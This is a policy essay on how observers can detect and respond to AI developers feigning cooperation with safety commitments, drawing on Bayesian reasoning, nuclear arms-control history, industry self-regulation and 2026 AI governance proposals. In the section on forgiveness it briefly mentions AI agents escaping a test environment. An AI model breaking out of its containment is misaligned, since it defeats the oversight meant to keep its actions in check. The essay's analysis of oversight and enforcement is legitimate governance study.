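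Suppose public trust is worth $500 million to both a sincere developer and one feigning cooperation. Hiring an auditor costs $10 million, so both do it. Letting evaluators read internal messages costs the sincere developer $200 million, because some trade secrets may leak. It costs the feigning developer $1 billion, because the evaluators would also discover its plans. At those costs, only the sincere developer gains by agreeing.

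In practice, sincere developers sometimes have more to lose from granting access than feigning ones do. A sincere developer with unusually valuable secrets may refuse access, and a feigning one may grant it after moving its sensitive conversations elsewhere. Observers can therefore only estimate how likely a developer is to be stalling.

### What a missed milestone is worth as evidence

Suppose an observer is 70 per cent confident that a developer is sincere, and that sincere developers meet a given milestone 80 per cent of the time while feigning ones meet it 40 per cent of the time. Among 100 such developers, 70 are sincere and 14 of those miss the milestone. Of the 30 feigning developers, 18 miss it. So 14 of the 32 that miss are sincere, and the observer's confidence should fall to 44 per cent. After a second, independent miss, it should fall to 21 per cent.

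If the developer meets the milestone instead, confidence rises only to 82 per cent, because many feigning developers would have met it too. If feigning developers would meet it only 10 per cent of the time, confidence would rise to 95 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for four kinds of milestone. The rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on them.

| Milestone | Sincere developers meet it | Feigning developers meet it | Confidence if met | Confidence if missed |
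|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as hiring an auditor of one's choice | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Moderately revealing | 80% | 40% | 82% | 44% |
| Revealing, such as private interviews with staff | 80% | 10% | 95% | 34% |
| Very hard, such as security against the best state hackers | 30% | 5% | 93% | 63% |

Governments and rivals should first demand milestones that a sincere developer can usually meet and a feigning one usually won't. They learn almost nothing when a developer meets an easy milestone, yet companies announce these most often. Meeting a very hard milestone is impressive, but most sincere developers will miss it, so governments and rivals will learn little from a miss after a long wait. Easy steps can still be worth demanding for the good they do.

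The observer should also ask early for the step that would reveal whether the developer is sincere. This is compatible with starting small, because a small step can reveal a lot. A sincere developer can allow ten private interviews, for example, with little effort and without putting the company at risk.

### What happens if the assumed rates are wrong

Nobody has measured how often sincere and feigning developers meet their deadlines. At most ten of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments met theirs. The example implies a similar rate, 68 per cent, for a group that mixes the two types. But the Seoul record can't show how the rate differs between them, because nobody knows which companies were sincere.

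Errors in the assumed rates can greatly change the observer's confidence. If the step is harder than outsiders think and sincere developers meet it only 60 per cent of the time, confidence is 61 per cent after one miss. After two, it is 51 per cent rather than 21. An observer who underestimates the difficulty will therefore accuse honest developers. If feigning developers are better at keeping up appearances and meet the step 80 per cent of the time, as often as sincere ones, confidence stays at 70 per cent whether or not a developer meets the step. Kreps and Wilson's model gives a reason to expect feigning developers to match sincere ones in the early stages.

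The calculation also assumes that the two misses are independent. If the same confidentiality dispute delayed both steps, the second miss adds little evidence, and confidence should stay near 44 per cent.

Observers who agree on all of this can still disagree about the developer, because they started from different opinions:

| Initial confidence | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|
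| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 70% | 44% | 21% |
| 90% | 75% | 50% |

A company's long-standing critics and admirers can thus see it miss the same two deadlines and reasonably reach different conclusions. It helps if both write down the rates they assume before the deadline, since afterwards they will be tempted to pick rates that suit the result.

### Iran's talks with the Europeans

Between 2003 and 2005, Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany about its nuclear programme, with Hassan Rouhani as its lead negotiator. In October 2003, Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, ten days before a deadline set by the IAEA's board, which could refer the country to the UN Security Council.

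Rouhani later told an Iranian audience that Iran had been installing equipment at Isfahan while it talked to the Europeans in Tehran, and that the calm created by the talks had helped it finish the plant (Rouhani, 2005, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*). The Isfahan plant turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich. He also said that Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems.

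In 2013, after Rouhani became president, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited a version of the Isfahan passage, which he attributed to a book from 2011, as proof of deceit. Mondoweiss (2013) quotes him calling the new talks "a ruse" and "a ploy" and saying that Rouhani's strategy of "talking a lot and doing little" had worked before. In *PM Netanyahu's Statement On the opening of the UNGA*, he said Rouhani had "bragged" about misleading the West. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Iran's delegation at the United Nations rejected his accusations as "saber rattling". A summary of Judis's *Netanyahu's Shockingly Bad Iran Speech* (2013) calls the prime minister's account of Iran's recent history one-sided and hyperbolic.

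Netanyahu was right that Iran used the talks to make progress, since Rouhani said so himself. It is less clear that Iran deceived anyone about Isfahan. The October 2003 agreement covered enrichment and reprocessing, and only the November 2004 Paris agreement clearly extended the suspension to conversion, the work done at Isfahan. International inspectors already knew about the plant, and Iran had always called the suspension temporary. Rouhani also had a reason to boast, because hardliners at home accused him of giving too much away.

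The suspension also kept Iran's uranium enrichment very low for about two years, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on designing a weapon in the autumn of 2003. A party that was only stalling might not have gone that far, although it might have done so out of fear, because the United States had invaded Iraq a few months earlier.

What the record does show is that the first suspension was a poor test of intentions. If a country pauses only the work that it can't usefully continue or doesn't yet need, a sincere government and a feigning one would both agree to it. The Europeans would have learned more by asking for a pause at Isfahan from the start. AI developers could make the same kind of offer. For example, a company short of chips could promise not to begin a training run that it had no chips for. (The Iran deal of 2015, with its snapback,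 covered far more of the programme.)

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, including a working reactor and two larger ones under construction. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two modern reactors by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Both governments also agreed to move towards normal relations.

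Both sides contributed to the reactor project falling years behind. North Korea spent months resisting reactors of South Korean design. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground in the South during a spying mission, and work stopped until North Korea expressed regret. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many disliked the deal. The administration struggled to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. It did not ease the main economic sanctions until 2000. Builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

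Each government could point to the other's delays as proof of bad faith. Some American officials had expected the North Korean state to collapse before the reactors were finished, so a North Korean observer had reason to suspect that Washington was stalling. The delays alone can't show who was sincere, because a government that wants to deliver but can't get money from its parliament looks, from abroad, much like one that never meant to pay.

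International inspectors confirmed that North Korea's plutonium freeze held for eight years. The evidence against North Korea concerned uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea denied having admitted this. The deal broke down within months, and in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges.

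The Framework barely dealt with enrichment. It referred to an earlier declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced enrichment, so North Korea's programme did breach a commitment, though one peripheral to the deal. North Korea may have meant to cheat from the beginning, or it may have wanted a fallback in case the United States broke its promises. Either way, a hidden second programme was much stronger evidence than eight years of delays. If a developer promises to pause a training run, evaluators should likewise check what it does with the freed chips and staff.

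### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As public opinion of the whole chemical industry worsened, its main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. Companies graded their own progress each year, their chief executives signed the results, and the association expelled no company for falling short. Duke Chronicle (2002) noted that the program also involved few costs. Joining resembled the easy milestone in the table above.

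King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. In 1990, members were dirtier than similar firms, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

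When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, however, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They advised caution about claiming that the program had done harm, but were more confident that it had not helped. They also suggested innocent explanations for the gap. For example, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse at the start. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so nobody could tell from a single member's progress that anything was wrong.

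King and Lenox warned that such a program can serve as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once every company had the same certificate, outsiders could not tell the careful companies from the careless ones.

Later studies revised this picture in both directions:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
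|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants, weighted by toxicity |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year per 100 plants; a different method gave only 0.66 |
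| Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Compulsory outside certification from 2005 had no discernible effect on emissions |
| Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents |

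The first study dealt better with self-selection. Companies that expect trouble in cutting pollution may join to learn from others, and a simple comparison would then attribute problems they already had to the program. So the researchers used factors that made a firm more likely to join but should not affect the plant in question, such as regulatory pressure on the firm's other plants. The size of the effect is still uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by the same two researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, found no average reduction in pollution intensity, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the analysis.

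Companies had different incentives to prevent accidents and to cut pollution, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members plausibly kept their promises where doing so benefited them financially. If so, the fall in accidents was real and valuable, but we can infer little from it about whether they would have kept a promise that cost them money.

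Members may also have benefited in another way. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one firm's accident did to other firms rose after a major crisis and fell after the industry set up its program. Investors may have believed that the other firms had become safer, or the label may have reassured them.

It is unclear whether this was stalling. According to the earlier draft, Givel used confidential documents from the trade association to argue that the program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But an association can want that while its safety engineers work in earnest. The emissions data show that members did not deliver on pollution, but can't show that they never intended to.

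The studies of certification give reason to worry about the White House Accord, which relies on outside auditors. Certifiers in Responsible Care examined management systems, but a company can have a well-documented system and still have high emissions. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise confirm that a monitoring team exists but miss that its monitoring doesn't work.

### Signs of stalling and their innocent explanations

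The three records suggest several signs of stalling that outsiders can look for. A sincere party can also show any of them, so each is paired with an innocent explanation and a way to test it.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party pauses only work that it could spare | Iran's first suspension | The other side accepted that scope | Whether it will pause the step that is holding it up |
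| It pursues the same goal by a route the deal barely covers | North Korean enrichment | It is insuring itself against the other side's default | Whether it discloses the second route when asked |
| Concessions come just before a decision on sanctions | Iran in 2003 | Deadlines make everyone decide | What it does in the quiet months afterwards |
| The reason for delay keeps changing | The reactors for North Korea | A large project meets several real obstacles | Whether it gave each reason before the due date or only after |
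| Outputs accumulate without an outcome | Responsible Care | Results take time, or better reporting reveals more problems | A comparison with similar parties outside the program |

These signs often occur together for a single reason, such as a lack of money, so an observer shouldn't treat three of them as three independent pieces of evidence.

Honest delay also tends to leave evidence. A company trying to hire evaluators has job advertisements, draft contracts and a budget that it can show. It can also warn the other parties before the due date and offer an interim check. Suppose 70 per cent of sincere developers running late would do this, but only 20 per cent of feigning ones, since a check would deprive them of the time they hoped to gain. If an observer's confidence in the developer's sincerity had fallen to 44 per cent after a missed milestone, it could then return to 73 per cent if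 the developer gave the warning and accepted the check. If the developer did neither, confidence should fall to 23 per cent.

### The charge against the Senate forums

In autumn 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed "insight forums" on AI. The guests included the heads of the leading developers, academics, trade unions and civil rights groups. In May 2024, the senators published a roadmap that left legislation to the Senate's committees and called for $32 billion in public spending on AI research and development.

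Kak and Myers West, directors of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that senators already had plenty of evidence and proposals, and that the forums diverted momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. They added that the companies "certainly know the difference" between a list of proposals and enforceable law, and that little time was left to pass anything.

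The case fits several signs of stalling. The forums produced the roadmap, but Congress passed no broad AI law. The delay suited developers that preferred not to have such a law. And because the meetings were closed, unlike a hearing, the public could not see who argued for waiting.

There are innocent explanations too. Most senators knew little about AI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made it a political subject. The roadmap did not stop all legislation. On the day it appeared, the Senate Rules Committee advanced three bills on AI in elections, though none of them became law. Above all, Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though no forums had slowed it down. A broad AI law would probably have failed in that Congress anyway, so the lack of one is weak evidence about why the senators held the forums.

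Kak and Myers West carefully wrote "functioned as", which describes an effect rather than a plan. Their claim about the effect is plausible but hard to prove. Accusing developers of feigned cooperation would also require evidence of what they did with the time. If a company called for regulation in the forum while its lobbyists worked against specific bills, it would be using a second route, as North Korea did. Supporting a bill with binding duties would count against the charge. Attendance is almost worthless as evidence, because every company would accept an invitation from the majority leader.

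### The charge that Anthropic's calls for restraint serve its share offering

In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic published its essay on the possible benefits of a slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes the timing and adds that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.

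Karpf (2026) gives a more careful version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written five days after Amodei's September essay. He believes Amodei is sincerely worried, but that the worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

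The timing of Anthropic's call to slow down is weak evidence that it is feigning. A company preparing a share offering takes some step towards it every few weeks, so almost anything it published in 2026 would have come soon after one. Its wish to raise money isn't much better evidence, because a sincere Anthropic would share that wish and would also say that safety requires it to stay at the frontier. It is also unclear whether a call to slow down helps sell shares. Talk of dangerous power may impress investors, but the prospect of slower growth and stricter rules should worry them.

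Some critics have also quoted the company selectively. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that the company had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it". In the same answer, he compared AI to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that people might one day want the option to ease off. This is consistent with the essay, which asked for the option to pause rather than an actual pause, though he did not promise to slow down. People who expect disaster on the current course will see such an option as a dodge, but those who think the danger is uncertain can reasonably see it as a precaution.

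Anthropic admitted METR's evaluators without keeping a veto over their findings on risks, a step that a purely feigning developer would find uncomfortable. OpenAI's narrower agreements are weaker evidence of good faith. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will provide a real check. He writes that bank supervisors have power because the law requires their presence, whereas evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

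The dispute is partly about one number in the earlier calculation, the chance that a feigning developer would admit evaluators on these terms. Suppose a sincere developer would admit them 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks a feigning one would do so only 20 per cent of the time should go from 70 to 91 per cent confident that Anthropic is sincere. Someone who expects the evaluators to be harmless, and puts the figure at 60 per cent, should go only to 78 per cent. The first reports by METR's team should help to show which estimate is closer, particularly if they contain something Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet.

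METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of improvement is an ambiguous test of this. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, which was calling for restraint, but investors may have welcomed it, so Anthropic could have had a commercial reason to let METR publish it.

The two-type model also omits the kind of company Karpf describes, which means what it says but will still put its business first when the two conflict. Such a developer is not feigning cooperation, but it would behave much like Kreps and Wilson's weak monopolist, meeting the milestones that do little harm to its business and dropping the one that would do a lot, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. For a rival deciding whether to rely on the company, this possibility matters about as much as deceit.

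Anthropic would give stronger evidence by making a decision that costs it money and that no recent incident forced on it, such as postponing a finished and profitable model because evaluators had not completed their work. Its statements to investors are also more informative than an essay, because American securities law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements in share-offering documents. A general warning that safety measures might reduce revenue would be weak evidence, since lawyers routinely add such warnings. A specific statement that Anthropic will delay releases under named conditions, with an estimate of the lost sales, would be expensive to make insincerely.

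## What can be done when cooperation appears to be feigned?

In 1961, the strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?". Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were so focused on how to detect violations that they were neglecting how to respond to them. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his point that a state that expects to be caught will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

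In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé sorted the possible reactions to cheating. World opinion may turn against the cheat, and the injured country may respond politically. It may also take military measures, either to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or to go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget. He also doubted that restoring the old situation would deter anyone, since a country would gain by cheating undetected and, if caught, would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

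In the earlier model of two developers, the only penalty for cheating is that the rival starts racing again. That deters a developer that values mutual restraint. But a developer that signed only to gain time never expected the restraint to last, so it loses little when the race resumes. Deterring such a developer takes a punishment beyond renewed racing, which governments may hesitate to impose because it can hurt them too.

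Roberts adds that many members of a pact may not feel threatened by a given breach. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Members may also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

### When to escalate

Governments and rivals have to act before they know whether a developer is feigning. Let q be the probability that it is, estimated from its conduct as in the previous section. Let W be the cost of punishing a sincere developer, and D the cost of tolerating a feigning one for another stage. Escalating costs (1 − q)W on average, and waiting costs qD, so it is better to escalate when

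q > W/(W + D).

With W = 2 and D = 3, the threshold is 40 per cent. The observer in the earlier example began with a suspicion of 30 per cent, and one missed milestone raised it above the threshold, to 56 per cent.

Faster growth in capabilities raises D, because a feigning developer can achieve more in one stage. If D doubles to 6, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and if it doubles again, to 14 per cent. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every four months. If D grew at the same pace, which it need not, both doublings would take eight months. The observer with a 30 per cent suspicion would then escalate before the developer had missed a commitment. Once the threshold is that low, it makes more sense to impose the same checks on every developer than to accuse one of them.

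D should include only the harm that escalation would prevent. If a sanction would prevent half the harm, D is 1.5 and the threshold rises to 57 per cent. Iklé's problem is the extreme case, in which the sanction would prevent none of the harm and no degree of suspicion justifies using it.

### The enforcement pyramid

A mild response costs a sincere developer less than a severe one, so it needs less suspicion to justify it. The best-known scheme for ordering responses comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*. Their enforcement pyramid has six levels, and regulators use the lower ones most:

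1. **Persuasion.** The regulator explains the rule and asks the company to comply.
2. **Warning letter.** It states the breach and what will follow if the company does not correct it.
3. **Civil penalty.** The company pays a fine.
4. **Criminal penalty.** Prosecutors charge the company or its managers.
5. **Licence suspension.** The company has to stop the activity for a time.
6. **Licence revocation.** The company loses the right to carry on the activity.

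The regulator applies tougher measures if the company resists and eases them when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with a severe sanction as a last resort will seldom need it, because companies know it is available. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) makes the same point about taxpayers, most of whom respond to persuasion but know that the authority could use coercion.

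A second pyramid covers whole industries, with self-regulation at the bottom and detailed government rules at the top. "Enforced self-regulation" is in between: each company writes its own rules, and the government approves and enforces them. California's SB 53 comes close to this, except that developers do not need the state's approval for their frameworks. American developers do not need a licence to train a model, so the top two levels of the first pyramid do not apply to them.

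The threshold formula can help in choosing a level of response. In this table, W and D are the extra cost and the extra harm prevented compared with the response in the row above. The values are invented.

| Response | Extra W | Extra D | Use it when suspicion exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation and an interim check | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Inspect | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Block the next release | 2 | 3 | 40% |
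| Suspend permission to train | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The observer should ask for an inspection at the initial suspicion of 30 per cent. One missed milestone would justify blocking a release. A second, independent miss would raise the suspicion to 79 per cent and justify a suspension.

### How well the pyramid works

According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), Braithwaite thinks the approach became influential because it reconciles conflicting evidence that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. However, Nielsen and Parker (2009) observed in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. The two later studied businesses that had dealt with Australia's competition regulator. The results supported the theory, but only a minority of the businesses saw the regulator as responsive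 (Parker and Nielsen, 2011). A company has no reason to change its conduct if it doesn't notice that its conduct affects how the regulator treats it.

Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. *Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested a related scheme in which a participant's record determined the likelihood of inspection and the size of the fine. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted. In *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite also cites a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found that combinations of measures deterred such crime more reliably than single measures.

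Most of this evidence comes from regulators that deal with many companies and many small violations. The critique *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that a regulator may have to start near the top of the pyramid when a risk is catastrophic. This objection is strong for AI. A feigning developer could also use the pyramid to gain time. If a regulator spent 60 days on each level, the developer would have eight months before it faced suspension, during which the length of tasks that models can manage would quadruple at the recent pace. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting a time limit for each level and skipping levels when the possible harm is irreversible.

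### Why some forgiveness helps

The pyramid is a form of tit-for-tat, treating the other side as it treated you last time. Strict tit-for-tat works badly when parties make mistakes. Suppose one of two sincere developers wrongly concludes that the other cheated, and retaliates. The two then take turns retaliating until another mistake happens to end the cycle. In the long run, however rare the mistakes, each cooperates only half the time. With the earlier payoffs (t = 5, c = 3, p = 1, s = −5), they average 1 per quarter, the same as in an open race.

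A generous version of tit-for-tat forgives some breaches at random. If both developers forgive one apparent breach in ten and 1 per cent of their moves go wrong, each cooperates about 92 per cent of the time and earns about 2.5 on average. But too much forgiveness rewards cheating. A developer that always cheats earns 5 when its partner forgives and 1 when it doesn't, so it averages more than the 3 from mutual restraint if its partner forgives more than half the time.

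Contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for its own mistake without hitting back, so the retaliation ends after one round. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared it with generous tit-for-tat. They added both to 63 strategies from an earlier computer tournament and made 1 per cent of choices go wrong. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against strategies that had not adapted to mistakes. Once the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving itself open to exploitation.

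In their simulations, the party that made the mistake knew about it. A developer whose agents escape from a test environment is in a similar position, and can show contrition by reporting the accident, accepting a pause and not retaliating against those who demanded it. Contrition doesn't help after a false alarm, because the accused developer has done nothing wrong and sees the sanction as unprovoked. An inspection or some generosity is then needed. The generosity should be limited to small breaches, because if a regulator is known to forgive every first offence, any developer feigning cooperation can commit one breach without being punished.

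### Practical responses and their costs

A party that suspects feigned cooperation can also change the terms of the arrangement so that a developer gains less by stalling. Each change has drawbacks, some of which affect sincere developers.

| Response | What a feigning developer loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter stages | Time between checks | More work for evaluators, and some results take longer than a stage |
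| Rewards paid only on delivery | The benefit of merely promising | A sincere developer has to pay for the work first |
| Deadlines that talks do not suspend | Time gained by negotiating | A sanction may arrive days before a genuine settlement |
| Inspection on demand | Time to hide evidence | Disruption, and a greater risk to trade secrets |
| A shifted burden of proof | The benefit of inconclusive evidence | A sincere developer may be unable to prove that it complied |
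| Graded sanctions | The hope that the only penalty is too severe to use | A developer may treat the small ones as fees |
| A stated way back | The excuse that complying would gain it nothing | It can comply briefly and then start again |

Shorter stages also allow more patience. If D is proportional to the length of a stage, cutting a stage from six months to three reduces D from 3 to 1.5 and raises the threshold for escalating from 40 to 57 per cent. However, METR has typically taken about three months to start a project and publish its findings, so a much shorter stage could end before there was any evidence.

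In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), Braithwaite also argues that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets, because companies are more likely to play games with a regulator than with competitive markets. If a government pays developers for hiring auditors, they will hire auditors but may do little else. Rewards should therefore depend on an outcome that an independent evaluator has confirmed. To prevent repeated stalling, the government can make a developer go longer without a breach each time before it regains its earlier standing, for example one quarter after the first breach and four after the second.

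### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions were to remain until it did. A special commission, UNSCOM, inspected the country together with the IAEA.

Iraq often obstructed the inspectors and partly gave way when pressure rose. In September 1991 its forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents about the nuclear programme. In 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had refused for two years. In July 1995, after inspectors had assembled strong evidence, it admitted to an offensive biological programme that had produced agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected a month later, Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons with the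 agents, and handed over crates of documents it had been hiding.

These concessions were real, but support for the sanctions still weakened. Roberts writes that the Council was united for several years. Then some permanent members became eager to trade in Iraqi oil. In October 1997, five of the fifteen members, including Russia, China and France, abstained on a resolution threatening new travel restrictions.

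The following February, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over its refusal to open presidential sites. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and negotiated access, and the strikes did not take place. By August Iraq had suspended its cooperation with inspections. In November it again agreed to cooperate, with American bombers already in the air. UNSCOM reported in December that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and inspections did not resume for almost four years.

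Of the responses in the table, inspection on demand did the most good. The inspectors supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and uncovered the biological programme. Deadlines worked badly because talks could suspend them. The sanctions were hardly graded, since short of bombing the Council had little besides a broad embargo that hurt ordinary Iraqis. It was also unclear what Iraq had to do to get the sanctions lifted. According to Roberts, American leaders suggested that they would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone, even if UNSCOM found no banned weapons. That gave Iraq less reason to finish disarming.

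Requiring Iraq to prove that it had disarmed caused the worst trouble. After invading in 2003, the United States found no stockpiles. Its investigators concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 without keeping records that could prove it. Many people who had for years rightly suspected Iraq of deceiving the inspectors were wrong about which weapons it still had. An AI developer that deletes a dangerous model could also have trouble proving that it did so. An agreement that shifts the burden of proof to developers should therefore require them to keep tamper-resistant records from the start, including what they delete and who witnessed it.

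### The case for voluntary control

Most of these responses are hard to impose on a company that can leave the scheme. If voluntary promises fail, a government can make them law, but the Trump administration prefers not to. On the day of the Accord, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He argues that heavy regulation would help China win the AI race and that differing state laws would stifle the industry.

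The administration also relies on existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson both promise to enforce it strictly, and that the new AI task force is considering how liability law applies to AI companies. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force has commissioned a report on cyber risks, biological risks and control of models. A voluntary scheme is also easier to correct than a statute, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

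But the same speed is also worrying. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks" and called self-policing "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, as saying the Biden administration already knew that pledges alone would not be enough. The administration followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump later revoked.

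The pyramid also suggests that self-regulation works best when companies believe the government will impose something stricter if they fail. By opposing legislation, the administration weakens the threat that would make its own Accord more effective. The FTC and the states supply part of that threat, and Congress may supply more because Democrats take control in January 2027, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes.

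Critics of regulation fear that a law would entrench the largest companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already have the Accord's four layers, so writing them into law would mainly burden smaller competitors. A size threshold would answer much of this objection. A framework that Anthropic proposed earlier would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). However, a size threshold would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

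### Amodei's principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
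2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party it has authorised, tests models and audits developers. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
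5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities can block training or deployment if a model reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

The second and fifth principles would give regulators the top of the pyramid, which the Accord lacks. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the law.

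Anthropic also announced some voluntary steps. It has postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety measures are not ready. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, which is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter period is reasonable for a company whose rivals have made no such promise.

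The postponement is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, since a company that delays for six weeks or more can lose part of its lead. But Anthropic had released new frontier models that same month, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready to start in November anyway. As with Iran's first suspension, how much the pause shows depends on whether the company could easily do without the work. METR's embedded team may be able to find out.

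The blogger Zvi (thezvi) supports the principles but doubts they would have enough force. He thinks a developer could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid, and points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but treats a separate policy as the real one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

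### Four ways to slow developers by law

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out in more detail how a law could slow AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, which the group calls tentative.

| Option | How the government would enforce it | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving frontier models | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | It generates training data in advance for later use |
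| Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside the company check the shares | A friendly customer generates training data and sends it back |
| A ban on using models for AI research until about nine months after their training | Auditors check what the models are doing | It disguises research as ordinary work |
| A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe | Several outside assessors estimate the risk | It presses the assessors for low estimates |

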